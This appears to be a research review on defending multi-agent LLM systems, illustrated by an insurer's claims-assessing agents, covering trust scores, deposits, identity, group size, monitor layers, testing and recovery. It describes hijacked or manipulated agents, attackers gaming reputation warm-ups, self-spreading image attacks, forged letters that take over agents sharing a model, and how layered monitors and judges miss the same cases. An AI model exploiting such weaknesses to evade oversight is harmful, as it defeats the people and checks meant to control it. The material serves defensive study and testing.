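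Graduated authority gives more power to any agent that builds a good record, including an attacker. Suppose a new assessor has a cap of $500, which rises to $5,000 after 100 clean claims, and staff typically notice fraud after ten payments. An attacker could take up to $5,000 by cheating at once, or up to $50,000 by waiting for the higher cap. Attackers gamed Abedini and colleagues' warm-up, which suggests that this is a realistic worry. The insurer should base the highest cap on how much it can afford to lose before anyone notices, however good the agent's record is.

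Automatic cancellation also has a weakness. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a client may report false failures to damage a competitor's agent. If a drop in reputation also cancels the agent's permissions, a few false reports could stop its work and the work of everyone it has hired. The insurer could reduce this risk by requiring evidence for each reported failure, but that would slow the response to a real attack.

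The paper proposes these measures but reports no experiments. Signatures, narrowing tokens and payments held in escrow are established techniques outside AI, but it is unclear how well they work when agents use them. There is much less evidence for tying permissions to reputation, cancelling permissions automatically, or the paper's proposed liability rules and panels of AI adjudicators.

### Who answers for the damage

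Suppose the insurer hires a surveying company's agent, which hires another company's agent to analyse photographs. The second agent makes a mistake, and the insurer overpays by $3,000. Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, the insurer claims the money from the surveying company, which then claims it from the company that analysed the photographs. The surveying company can't avoid liability by blaming a subcontractor that the insurer didn't choose. Its agent also delivers the work with signed evidence that it checked the photograph analysis.

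In a long chain, a customer can't reasonably inspect every agent. The paper therefore proposes liability firebreaks, points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human for new authority. Accepting liability protects the customer only to the extent that there is money to pay for the damage. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can hold an AI system itself accountable, and they advise organisations to assign responsibility to particular roles before anything goes wrong. The people in those roles also need real control, and Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting a human in a chain merely to absorb the blame.

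In their version of a deposit, the hired agent backs its promise by paying money into escrow before it starts. The client can challenge the result within a set period by posting a matching deposit. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who loses the money. If nobody discovers an error until after that period, only the agent's reputation suffers. This would be a problem for the insurer if an annual audit revealed an inflated invoice after the period had ended.

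The size of the deposit matters as well. Suppose a fraud earns g if it succeeds, and the client detects it with probability q, in which case the cheat gets nothing and loses the deposit D. Cheating loses money on average only if

D > g(1 − q)/q.

To deter a $3,000 fraud, the deposit must exceed $3,000 if the insurer detects such frauds half the time, and $27,000 if it detects one in ten. In a sample bid that Tomašev and colleagues use to illustrate a message format, an agent asks for about $5 and posts a bond of 50 cents. If the agent had nothing else to lose, it would profit on average by taking the fee without doing the work, unless the client caught it at least 91% of the time.

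Deposits also penalise only the agent's owner, who may not be the one cheating. If an outsider hijacks the surveying company's agent, the company loses its deposit. This gives the company a reason to secure its agent better, but it doesn't deter the attacker, who loses nothing.

Hu and colleagues built a system in which software records violations on a shared ledger and takes the offender's deposit. In their tests, it detected six kinds of attack better than two existing methods, with average relative gains of 15.0% and 16.6% in a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms. They did not test whether the risk of losing a deposit changes anyone's behaviour.

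The typical delay was under 174 milliseconds, but that excludes the time taken to fill a batch of 128 records. A group that produces ten records an hour would take nearly 13 hours to fill a batch. The system also verifies signatures only after the batch closes, which suits an audit but is far too late for a payment agent.

### Agents from other organisations

When a repair firm's agent sends an invoice, the insurer can't look up that agent in its own staff directory. The two companies need a shared registry that links each agent to the person or organisation that answers for it, which Reid and colleagues call its principal. They also need to agree on what their words mean. A field marked "authorised" might mean that a manager approved the repair, or only that the policy covers it. Reid and colleagues suggest that before committing to a deal, both agents restate its terms in a fixed format,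 so that their principals can compare the two versions.

Each company keeps its own logs, so the registry also has to let an investigator combine them. If the repair firm and the insurer each sign their records, neither can later alter its own unnoticed. Honest records may still conflict, and someone has to resolve those disputes.

A registry is of little use if a banned agent can return cheaply. If a new identity costs $50 and one fraud earns $3,000, a cheat can discard each identity after use. Requiring a refundable deposit for each identity raises the cost, but by much less than the deposit itself if the identities only praise one another and do nothing that would forfeit it. If the deposit is $1,000, an attacker who creates 100 identities ties up $100,000, which at 5% annual interest costs only about $417 a month. An honest repair firm with little cash might find the deposit harder to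 afford.

Linking identities to sponsors works better, because 100 endorsements from one sponsor then count as one and a ban applies to all its agents. A sponsor might still get around this by setting up new companies. Reid and colleagues suggest allowing at most one root credential per human, but the usual checks, such as official documents, phone numbers and bank cards, are hard to apply at scale.

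### Agents on the open internet

A customer's personal agent may contact the insurer from anywhere, and no registry covers every such agent. Commercial platforms can issue credentials to the agents they host, but an agent run on a home computer has no comparable issuer, so a missing credential does not prove bad intent. Reid and colleagues recommend assuming that any unknown agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first.

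For the insurer, default distrust means treating the personal agent's messages like a customer's letter. The messages can describe a loss but can't redirect a payment. If the agent asks for payment to a new bank account, the insurer can ask the customer to confirm the change through a channel the agent doesn't control. The insurer can also limit how much it commits to any unknown agent, and refuse to follow links or connect to services that such an agent suggests.

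Withdrawing a credential is also harder without a central provider, because there's no reliable way to notify everyone who might check it. Current decentralised systems make credentials expire quickly to deal with this, which doesn't suit agents that run for months.

Card payments are further along, probably because banks already know who their customers are. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some Commonwealth Bank and Westpac customers authorise an agent to buy things for them. The shop, its bank and the customer's bank can all see that an agent made the purchase, but this doesn't show that the agent chose what the customer wanted.

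### Protocols and standards in 2026

Several protocols let agents from different companies work together, but none of the four that Tomašev and colleagues reviewed in February 2026 covered all the payment agent's questions. Later versions may cover more of them.

| Protocol | What it standardises | What it offers for authority | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connections between models and tools or data | One channel that makes calls easy to log | Partial permissions, support for long delegation chains, reputation and liability |
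| Agent2Agent (A2A) | How agents find each other and manage tasks | A card that lists an agent's abilities | A standard place for a chain of signatures, and a check that finished work is sound |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Permission for an agent to spend money | Signed mandates that cap spending | Checks on the quality of work, escrow, and a way to recover payments |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Dealings between shopping agents and sellers | Cryptographic proof that a payment was authorised | Full support for tasks other than commerce |

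AP2 comes closest to what the payment agent needs, because a mandate could limit the agent to $5,000 per claim, but it would not show that the repair firm had replaced the carpet. To fill that gap, Tomašev and colleagues propose adding a field to A2A tasks that states in advance what evidence the worker must supply, so that an agent that can't supply it declines the job. This proposal has not been tested either.

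Official standards work was also still preliminary at the start of 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a February concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked organisations how AI agents differ from other software, which identity and access standards already existed or were emerging, and how those standards might need to change for agents.

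According to Reid and colleagues, the technical standards for portable identities and credentials were mature by August 2026, but no widely trusted body issued them to agents. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free certificates automatically. Software companies may also implement the same standards differently, and no institution has clearly taken responsibility for making their systems compatible. These obstacles matter much less inside a single organisation. Reid and colleagues consider existing technology sufficient to link each agent to a responsible person, so the insurer can do this for its own assessors without waiting for a new standard.

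## What happens as the number of agents grows

Suppose the insurer expands from three assessors to 1,000 after a season of storms. Most of the experiments described so far used ten agents or fewer, and findings on larger groups seem to conflict. Two studies report that bigger groups cope better with bad agents, and two report that bigger groups are worse at working together. The studies used different measures of success and added different numbers of bad agents as the group grew.

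### Where size helps

In *ResMAS*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that fail at random. Groups of 10, 15 and 20 agents, all running Qwen2.5-32B, answered a question, revised their answers twice after reading some of the other agents' answers, and took a majority vote. In every round, each agent had the same chance of giving a random answer, which the researchers varied from 0 to 100%. They define resilience as the group's average accuracy over this range divided by its accuracy without faults. A group unaffected by faults would score 1, while a lone agent would score about 0.5 because its accuracy falls steadily as the chance of failure rises.

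Averaged over three settings for the number of links, resilience rose from 0.81 with 10 agents to 0.85 with 20 on hard mathematics problems, and from 0.785 to 0.835 on multiple-choice questions. On chess moves it hardly changed, at 0.81 with 10 agents, 0.79 with 15 and 0.81 with 20. The bigger groups also had more links, so these averages don't isolate the effect of size. Among groups with 30 links, going from 10 agents to 15 raised resilience in mathematics from 0.81 to 0.85 but lowered it in chess from 0.81 to 0.78.

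These groups used links and instructions that Zhou and colleagues had optimised. Groups built with G-Designer, an older method that optimises only the links, did much worse. On the multiple-choice questions, with three links per agent, their resilience fell from 0.50 with 10 agents to 0.38 with 20, below the score of a lone agent. This may be partly because G-Designer tends to route messages through a few central agents.

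In these tests the expected share of failing agents was the same at every group size, so a group of 20 had on average twice as many failures as a group of 10. A vote can still produce the right answer, because agents that fail at random rarely give the same wrong answer. The insurer probably wouldn't get the same benefit from extra assessors that share errors or lie together.

Abedini and colleagues also found that larger groups were generally safer, but they kept the number of attackers fixed. Each group had four, six or eight agents, one of them an attacker, so the attacker's share fell from 25% to 12.5% as the group grew. They counted how often the attacker turned an honest agent's right answer into a wrong one. Adding honest agents helped most where the attacker was already in a weak position, such as at the edge of a star-shaped network.

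### Where size hurts

Berdoz and colleagues tested the effect of group size with no hostile agents. Groups of four reached valid agreement on a number in 46.6% of runs, and groups of 16 did so in 33.3%. The overall rate was 41.6%, which implies about 45% for groups of eight if each size had the same number of runs. In that case, most of the drop came between eight and 16 agents.

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of honest agents on five coordination problems from computer science. The agents had to agree on 0 or 1, elect a single leader, pair off with neighbours, divide into teams with no two neighbours on the same team, or choose a minimal set of coordinators that covered every link. Each agent could write only to its neighbours. After a fixed number of rounds, every agent gave its final answer, and a run succeeded only if the whole network had solved the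 problem.

Ten models attempted these problems in groups of four, eight and 16, and success generally fell as the groups grew. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 80% of the problems overall. Grötschla and colleagues then tested groups of 20 to 100 agents with a cheaper model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved almost none at 100 agents. These models date from early 2025, so newer ones may succeed in larger groups.

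The transcripts suggest some reasons for the failures. Agents sometimes settled on a common plan too late to carry it out, and some followed a plan without telling their neighbours. They also generally accepted what their neighbours told them, including mistaken claims about the network. But some agents noticed conflicts between their neighbours' choices and helped resolve them.

Groups of 16 agents can reach agreement. In the main test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved every agreement problem at all three group sizes. Their task was easier than the one Berdoz and colleagues set, because the agents had only two values to choose from and didn't need to vote to stop. Copies of one model may also tend to pick the same value by default. Such shared habits help when any common answer will do, but they are a weakness when agents check one another's answers.

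### Why the results differ

Both studies in which larger groups did worse required every honest agent to end up in the right state. Suppose each agent independently does so 99% of the time. All the agents succeed together 96% of the time in a group of four, 85% in a group of 16, 37% in a group of 100, and about once in 23,000 attempts in a group of 1,000. A majority of the same 1,000 agents would practically always be right. A large group's success rate can therefore depend heavily on whether the task needs all of its agents or only most of them.

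Real agents influence one another, so their success rates don't follow this calculation exactly. If independent slips had caused the failures in the number game, a success rate of 46.6% with four agents would imply about 5% with 16. The actual rate was 33.3%, so talking to one another probably helped the agents agree, though not enough to make agreement reliable.

The number of attackers matters just as much. The table shows how strongly each honest agent eventually believes the attackers' false answer. The values come from the Friedkin–Johnsen model of how opinions spread, with the same settings as the earlier example of four honest agents and one attacker. In the two columns for fully connected groups, every agent gives all its colleagues equal attention.

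| Agents in the group | One attacker, fully connected | A fifth of agents attack, fully connected | One attacker at the hub of a star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 18% | 31% | 67% |
| 100 | 2% | 29% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 29% | 67% |

A lone attacker in a fully connected group loses almost all its influence as the group grows. If the number of attackers grows with the group, extra honest agents provide hardly any protection. When the attacker is at the hub, group size makes no difference to what each honest agent believes, because each still hears only from the hub. In the experiments, attackers at the hub were somewhat less successful in larger groups, but not by enough to cancel the advantage of their position.

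Even in the first column, the attacker has to share the honest agents' attention with everyone else. Abedini and colleagues also worked out the case where the attacker always gets a fixed share. If the attacker in this example had a quarter of every agent's attention, it would keep each honest agent's belief at 33% in a group of any size. An assessor that writes the longest and most confident notes might achieve this, particularly if its colleagues read only a few of the 999 messages they receive.

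If the insurer added more honest assessors, a single hijacked assessor would have less influence. This would help little against an attacker that can hijack one in five assessors, however many there are, and even less against an attacker that controls the agent through which all the others communicate.

### A defence tested on 128 agents

*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence on a much larger group of 128 agents, which chatted in random pairs and exchanged images. One agent started with a manipulated image that made agents produce harmful output and pass the image on. Without a defence, almost every agent was showing the image's effects at the peak.

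The defence ran on only four of the 128 agents, or about 3%. When one of these guardians receives a suspicious image, it makes a harmless replacement that agents' memory systems retrieve in preference to the original. Ordinary agents then pass on the replacement as they would any other image, so the defender doesn't need access to every agent.

The guardians reduced the peak to between 55% and 78% of agents, depending on the attack. By round 50, no more than about 3% still showed the attack's effects. But roughly 90% of the agents had been infected at some point, so the defence mostly cured agents after the harm had started. If the insurer's payment agents were among those infected, they might already have sent the money. Increasing the number of guardians to 16, or one agent in eight, lowered the peak to nearly 40%.

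Wu and colleagues describe the undefended spread with an equation for the infected share of the group, r:

dr/dt = βr(1 − r)/2 − γr.

Here β is the chance that an infected agent infects the partner it questions, and γ is the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. The factor of one half appears because only half the agents ask questions in each round. The infection persists if β is greater than 2γ. This condition doesn't depend on the number of agents because each agent has only one partner per round. In the fully connected groups discussed earlier, every new agent is linked to all the others, so an error spreads more easily as the group grows.

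A larger group of this kind takes only a little longer to infect. If infection always succeeds and no agent recovers, the number of infected agents initially grows by half each round. At that rate, one infected agent becomes 128 in about 12 rounds, 1,000 in 17 and a million in 34. The spread slows once most partners are already infected, but an attack still needs only a few extra rounds to cover a group eight times as large. A defence that relies on a person noticing the problem therefore gets very little extra time in a larger group.

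This is the largest defence test among the studies compared here, but all 128 agents used the same small model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, to save computing power. This also made the group more vulnerable. The test covered one kind of attack in one simulated environment, and Wu and colleagues expect the defence to need changes in groups that work differently.

### How tested groups compare with real ones

| Study | Largest group in the size test | Models | Kind of fault | Defence | Result |
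|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 20 | Qwen2.5-32B | Random answers, at a fixed rate per agent | Optimised links and instructions, then a majority vote | Resilience rose with size on two of three tasks |
| Abedini and colleagues | 8 | Five model families | One attacker | More honest agents | Attacks generally succeeded less often |
| Berdoz and colleagues | 16 | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | None | None | Valid agreement fell from 46.6% to 33.3% |
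| Grötschla and colleagues | 16 for ten models, 100 for one | Ten models from early 2025 | None | None | Success fell with size, to almost zero at 100 agents |
| Wu and colleagues | 128 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | One agent with an image that spreads | Four guardian agents | Over 95% of infected agents recovered, but about 90% had been infected |

Wu and colleagues tested only one group size, 128, in their main experiments, so the last row doesn't show whether the defence works better or worse as groups grow.

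Most tests of defences use far smaller groups. For example, *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) used five agents, two of them malicious. According to *WebWeaver* (2026), both studies and practical systems typically have two to ten agents. This range is only a rough guide, because the paper cites it to justify its own choice of 20 agents as large enough. But it fits what companies told Reid and colleagues in mid-2026, which was that groups designed to coordinate were still rare.

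Tests with five or ten agents may therefore be a reasonable match for many current products, but they are much weaker evidence about an insurer with 1,000 assessors. The tests are also hard to compare. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems and found that only 18 reported the exact number of agents.

Grötschla and colleagues cite OASIS, which simulated social interaction among a far larger group of one million agents but did not examine the defences described here.

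### What 1,000 agents would cost

If all 1,000 assessors write to one another, each sends 999 messages, so the group exchanges 999,000 messages per round. Ordinary software can easily send that many, but language models need a lot of compute to read them. At 200 tokens per message, each assessor would read about 200,000 tokens per round, and the group as a whole about 200 million.

The insurer can cut this cost by changing which agents message each other. In the table, agents send one message in each direction along every link.

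| Arrangement of 1,000 assessors | Controllers | Messages per round | Most messages any one agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone writes to everyone | 0 | 999,000 | 999 |
| One controller over all of them | 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| A tree with ten members under each controller | 111 | 2,220 | 11 |
| 200 separate groups of five | 0 | 4,000 | 4 |

A single controller needs the fewest messages, but it has to read 1,000 reports per round and may overlook the important one. The tree has 111 controllers. One hundred of them supervise ten assessors each, ten supervise those 100, and one supervises the ten. No controller reads more than ten reports and one instruction from above. But the top controller sees only ten summaries, each covering 100 assessors, and a warning from one assessor reaches it only if two controllers in turn decide to pass it on. If each passes on 90% of the warnings it receives,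 about one in five never reaches the top.

A tree also contains more controllers that can fail. A bad controller at the lowest level affects ten assessors, one just below the top affects 100, and the one at the top affects all 1,000. Suppose each controller independently has a 1% chance of being bad. The chance that at least one of the 111 is bad is 67%, and the chance that a bad controller affects at least 100 assessors is about 10%. A single controller has only a 1% chance of being bad, but would then affect all 1,000 assessors. The tree has that same risk at its top, in addition to the more common smaller failures. Spot checks of original claims by someone outside the tree would help with both problems, because they don't depend on the summaries.

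The insurer may not need one large group, since most claims are unrelated. It could split its 1,000 assessors into 200 groups of five, each voting on its own claims, so that a persuasive liar could reach only four colleagues. Suppose an attacker has hijacked 100 of the assessors. If the insurer assigns assessors to groups at random, the attacker will have a majority in about two groups. If the attacker can choose where its assessors go, it can put three in each of 33 groups and control those groups. The insurer should therefore make the assignments itself and reshuffle them regularly.

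Having all 1,000 assessors vote on every claim would be safer against these 100, because the honest assessors outnumber them nine to one, but it would use 200 times as many assessments per claim as a group of five. A full vote might make sense for a decision that affects every claim, such as how to read a new flood exclusion, although a person should probably make that decision.

### Why tolerating 333 faults is little comfort

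By the 3f + 1 rule, a group of 1,000 agents without a trusted counter can tolerate 333 Byzantine members. If each agent independently misbehaved on 10% of claims, about 100 would misbehave on a typical claim, and the number would practically never exceed 333.

But suppose 400 of the agents share a base model, and a flaw in it lets a single forged letter take control of all of them. The attacker then controls 67 more agents than the protocol can tolerate. The calculation for independent faults does not account for this. If one claim in 500 comes with such a letter, the guarantee fails on one claim in 500, however unlikely 334 separate failures may be.

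A trusted counter would help, because it raises the limit to 499 faulty agents. To force a tie, the 400 would then need 100 of the remaining 600, or only one in six, to vote the same way. Ordinary errors could supply some of those votes if the false answer is plausible.

Spreading the agents across more models helps the insurer. With five models and 200 agents on each, the system could tolerate a flaw in one model and 133 other faults. A flaw common to two of the models would still exceed the limit, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes, as earlier sections described. A designer should therefore check how many agents one flaw could affect before relying on a limit expressed as a number of agents. This check should include shared instructions and documents, which Yang and colleagues note can also make agents behave alike.

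The limit also holds only if the insurer knows who belongs to the group. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 agents are hostile, which is within the limit, and each of them starts one helper agent. If the helpers can vote, the group now has 600 hostile members out of 1,300, which exceeds its new limit of 433. Yang and colleagues argue that a claim that a group can tolerate a certain share of bad agents is incomplete without rules for who counts as a member. Of the 44 evaluations they reviewed, 42 kept membership fixed and the other two allowed only limited creation of new agents. The insurer can avoid this problem by giving votes only to assessors it has admitted itself.

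## Testing the defences and recovering from failure

A theoretical fault limit may not hold for the insurer's agents, so the insurer should test the group before letting it pay claims. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) recommend starting with simulations and raising the stakes gradually, because agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. The insurer can run settled claims through a copy of its system in which the payment agent moves no money.

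### An acceptance test

| Step | What the insurer runs | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One agent that handles whole claims alone | Whether the group is worth having |
| 2 | The group with no defences and no planted faults | How often the group errs by itself |
| 3 | One planted fault at a time, in every position, including the controller | Where a fault does the most damage |
| 4 | Several faults at once | How quickly the damage grows |
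| 5 | Each defence alone, against the same faults and against attackers that know how it works | What each defence achieves |
| 6 | All defences together, then with one removed at a time | Whether each defence still adds anything |

For every run, the insurer should record whether the result was right, how long it took, how many model calls it used, and which defences raised an alarm. It also has to decide in advance what counts as stopping a bad action. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) had language models judge whether to block dangerous actions by agents. One judge, which often referred cases to a human, missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. The lower figure applies to the insurer only if someone reads the referrals.

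The insurer should also log which model answers each call. Yang found that an older model had answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for Claude Opus 5, usually with no other sign of the change.

### Faults in every position

Huang and colleagues put the fault in a worker in all their main tests. The insurer should also corrupt the controller, the intake agent, the payment agent and the messages between them. It could use the tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), which inserts faults into messages, model calls and tool calls, and keeps matching logs of runs with and without the fault. Users still have to compare the logs themselves.

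Whether a group recovers can depend on where the fault occurs. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged messages between agents in more than 15,000 runs. They compared a chain, a hierarchy and a design they call flat, which is actually a chain with a second path from the worker directly to the agent that decides. With damaged messages, the flat design completed 53.0% of tasks, the chain 3.3% and the hierarchy 3.2%. The second path helped only when the fault occurred after the worker had produced its evidence. For earlier faults, the three designs did about equally well.

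On website administration tasks, the chain and the hierarchy still succeeded in 35% to 76% of runs when a tool's reply to the worker went missing, because the worker could often look again. They never succeeded when the worker's final evidence went missing.

Faults that leave a message readable are harder to notice. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when part of the message was missing and zero when the final evidence didn't arrive. The insurer's test should therefore include claim records that look complete but lack a document or a clause.

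Attackers that know the defence are a harder test than fixed attacks. *AgentSys* (2026) describes a defence that keeps untrusted text out of an agent's main memory and passes back only fixed fields. Fixed attacks succeeded 30.66% of the time without the defence and 0.78% with it. The rate rose to 1.43% when the attacker knew the design, and to 2.06% when a program repeatedly refined failed attacks. The defence held up well, but the test with fixed attacks gave a failure rate less than half the rate under refined attacks. The warm-up rule for trust scores did far worse against an informed attacker.

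### How many runs are enough

Suppose the defended group stops a planted fault in all of n independent runs. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
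| 25 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Anand and Pappas ran ten trials for each number of hostile agents, so their filter could get a perfect score even if it fails in one run out of four. To claim a failure rate below 1%, the insurer needs 299 runs without a failure, or 473 if one run fails. Comparing two designs can take more runs. If one design fails 10% of the time and the other 5%, the insurer needs about 435 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

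Only runs that test the defence count towards the sample size. *AgentShield* (2026) describes fake tools that act as traps for a hijacked agent, and reports no evasions in 1,728 attempts on commercial models. GPT-5-mini refused every attack before the attack could do anything, which shows that the model resisted but not that the traps work. On GPT-4o-mini, 43 attacks succeeded and the traps caught all of them. With no evasions in 43 attacks, the true evasion rate could still be as high as 6.7%, compared with 0.2% if all 1,728 attempts had tested the traps.

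Repeating the same claim also adds less information than testing a new one. If the insurer runs one carpet claim 299 times, it learns little about other claims. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, ran 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, but built them all from 24 cases.

The full programme would take 11,960 runs if every combination of four positions, two kinds of fault and five arrangements (no defence, each of three defences alone, and all three together) were tested 299 times. The insurer could instead run each combination 50 times, which would take 2,000 runs and expose the bad designs. It could then test the chosen design 299 times against each kind of fault in each position, which would take another 2,392 runs.

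### False alarms and the cost of exclusion

When bad agents are rare, a detector raises mostly false alarms, as happens with rare fraudulent claims. If 10 of 1,000 agents are bad, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of honest agents will flag about 59 agents, of which only 9 or 10 are bad. For half of the flagged agents to be bad, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 1% of honest agents.

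Excluding all 59 would remove one in 20 of the insurer's honest agents. That may be acceptable once, but if the detector runs every day and makes fresh mistakes each time, it will remove 64% of the honest agents within 20 days. A second independent check with the same error rates would reduce the flagged group to about nine bad agents and two or three honest ones. But if both checks use the same model, they may flag the same honest agents.

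Wrongly excluding an honest member does more harm in a small group. Four agents without a trusted counter can tolerate one liar, but three can't, so the group loses that protection if the detector removes an honest member. In a vote among three assessors, removing an honest one gives the liar half the votes.

Some designs therefore repair agents and keep the group's links in place. *INFA-Guard* (2026) replaces attackers with copies of an honest agent, but keeps agents that repeated an attacker's claims and corrects their answers. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) shifts a flagged model's internal activity towards the pattern of normal agents, and shifts it more if the agent has strayed further. This requires access to the model's internals. An insurer without such access could suspend a flagged agent's power to request payments while someone checks the agent, which does less harm than exclusion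 if the agent turns out to be honest.

### Why layers do not multiply

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends several independent controls at different layers, but layers that run on the same model are not independent. A forged letter that convinces the controller may also convince the assessors and the model that scores them. If a controller, a vote and a trust score each miss 10% of bad claims, all three together may therefore miss more than the one in 1,000 that multiplying the rates would give.

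*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) borrows a model of shared failures from reliability engineering. With probability γ, something the reviewers share makes them all miss a fault. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability q. The chance that all k reviewers miss it is

P(all miss) = γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ.

If γ is 5% and q is 5.3%, each layer misses about 10% of bad claims, as before. But all three miss 5.0% together, which is 50 times the rate we get by multiplying their individual miss rates. Adding layers can't bring the rate below γ. γ stays above zero even when the reviewers share nothing, because some faults are hard for everyone to catch.

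Yang measured how often defence layers miss the same cases by testing a set of 174 fixed rules and several language models on 560 actions that should have been blocked.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Using a judge from another company didn't help. DeepSeek's model shared about as many misses with the Claude and GPT judges as the Claude judges shared with one another. Better models may not help either, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable.

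A defence's accuracy when tested alone didn't predict its value in the stack. When referrals to a human counted as misses, the fixed rules caught on average 21.5 actions that three judges had let through, while a fourth judge caught 5.5. Expanding the rules lowered their own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught no more of the actions that three judges had let through. The last step of the acceptance test therefore removes one defence at a time.

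Fixed rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions on cloud and identity systems, which they didn't cover well. On another team's collection of risky code, their misses also overlapped more with the judges'. No attacker in any of these tests adapted to the rules, and one that knew them could write an action that matches none of them.

The insurer can test for shared misses by running every defence on every planted fault, even faults that another defence has already stopped. It then multiplies the defences' separate miss rates and compares the product with the share of faults that all the defences missed. The test needs many cases. On one of Yang's collections, the rules and any one judge never missed the same action, but with only 129 actions the true rate of shared misses could be as high as 2.3%.

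Waiting for two agents to disagree is a poor substitute for this test. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two agents sorted 82,332 cases and were each wrong about 19% of the time. Both were wrong on 13.4% of cases, compared with 3.8% if their errors had been independent. The agents agreed in 57% of the system's errors, and in 91% of the errors where it dangerously underestimated a case.

### Defences that cover different faults

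Defences combine well when each handles faults that the other can't. Zhou and colleagues tested two such defences. One resent lost messages and discarded duplicates. The other checked whether the evidence in a message was complete and consistent, and fetched it again if not. Of 106 failures in the unprotected group, the first defence fixed 67.9% and the second fixed the other 32.1%, with no overlap. With both in place, every task succeeded under all five kinds of fault.

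These faults were accidental, and the protection against them had limits. In a follow-up test, the protected chain failed all 18 runs when the fault also damaged the evidence that the group fetched again. The design with two paths passed all 18, but failed every run when the fault reached both paths. The insurer's final check should therefore get the customer's letter from the original store, not from an agent's copy.

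Success rates can also hide errors inside the group. In another test, the design with two paths completed every task even without protection, but an agent had accepted incorrect evidence in 97.2% of the faulty runs. Checking the evidence didn't change the success rate, but it eliminated the recorded cases of agents accepting incorrect evidence.

### Containing a failure

When an alarm proves real, the insurer should block outgoing payments first and then decide how much of the group to stop.

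| Response | When it fits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate one agent | The insurer knows which agent is bad | That agent's work and its vote |
| Cut some links | A false claim is spreading through a known file or channel | Corrections can't use those links either |
| Stop the whole group | Nobody knows who is affected, or the fault lies in a shared model or instruction | Every claim waits |

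Isolation has to cover permissions as well as messages, since an agent that can no longer message other agents may still have permission to request payments. The insurer should keep a copy of the agent's memory for investigators before replacing it. A replacement built from the same model and instructions, like the clean copies in DynaTrust, may have the same fault.

The insurer also needs to rehearse a shutdown. It can stop the controller in the middle of a test run, then count the workers still active and the payments they request. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting how many agents can run at once, which reduces the damage if a shutdown signal fails. They also want human reviewers to have the power to pause work and withdraw access, not just approve requests.

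*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) argues that an organisation should specify its recovery procedure when it deploys the agents, not after an incident. Recovery time matters because losses continue until the payments stop. If the group pays 20 false claims an hour at $1,000 each, a 30-minute delay between the alarm and the shutdown costs $10,000.

### Returning to a saved state

A saved state, or checkpoint, is a copy of the agents' memory and files from an earlier moment. The insurer needs one from before the fault entered the system, and the fault may have entered well before anyone noticed it. If a forged letter arrived on Monday and the alarm came on Thursday, Wednesday's copy contains the letter.

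A hijacked agent must not be able to reach the backups. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) found that both ordinary and protected backups could repair simple corruption, but only protected ones survived an attack that also targeted the agent's backups. Restoring from protected storage worked after all eight attacks tested. Each restore in the main test also erased the one legitimate change made since the backup, so the insurer should expect to redo some legitimate work.

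Restoring agents' memory without restoring their working environment can cause new errors. If an assessor's memory is reset to Monday's state but the shared claim file isn't, the assessor may repeat work or misread later entries. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's memory and working environment together, and keeps a record of failed attempts so that the agent can avoid repeating them.

Even an exact restore may be unsafe, because the outside world has changed since the state was saved. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) identifies five recurring kinds of failure after a rollback, involving the agent's own state, outside conditions, actions that come out differently the second time, and effects that persist. For example, a restored record might show a grant that the claims manager has since withdrawn, so the payment agent should recheck all authority after a restore.

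Payments are the clearest problem. *ACRFence* (2026) points out that a restored agent may repeat a transfer under a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a second payment. The insurer can prevent this by having ordinary software give each payment one fixed number, which lets the bank recognise and refuse a repeat.

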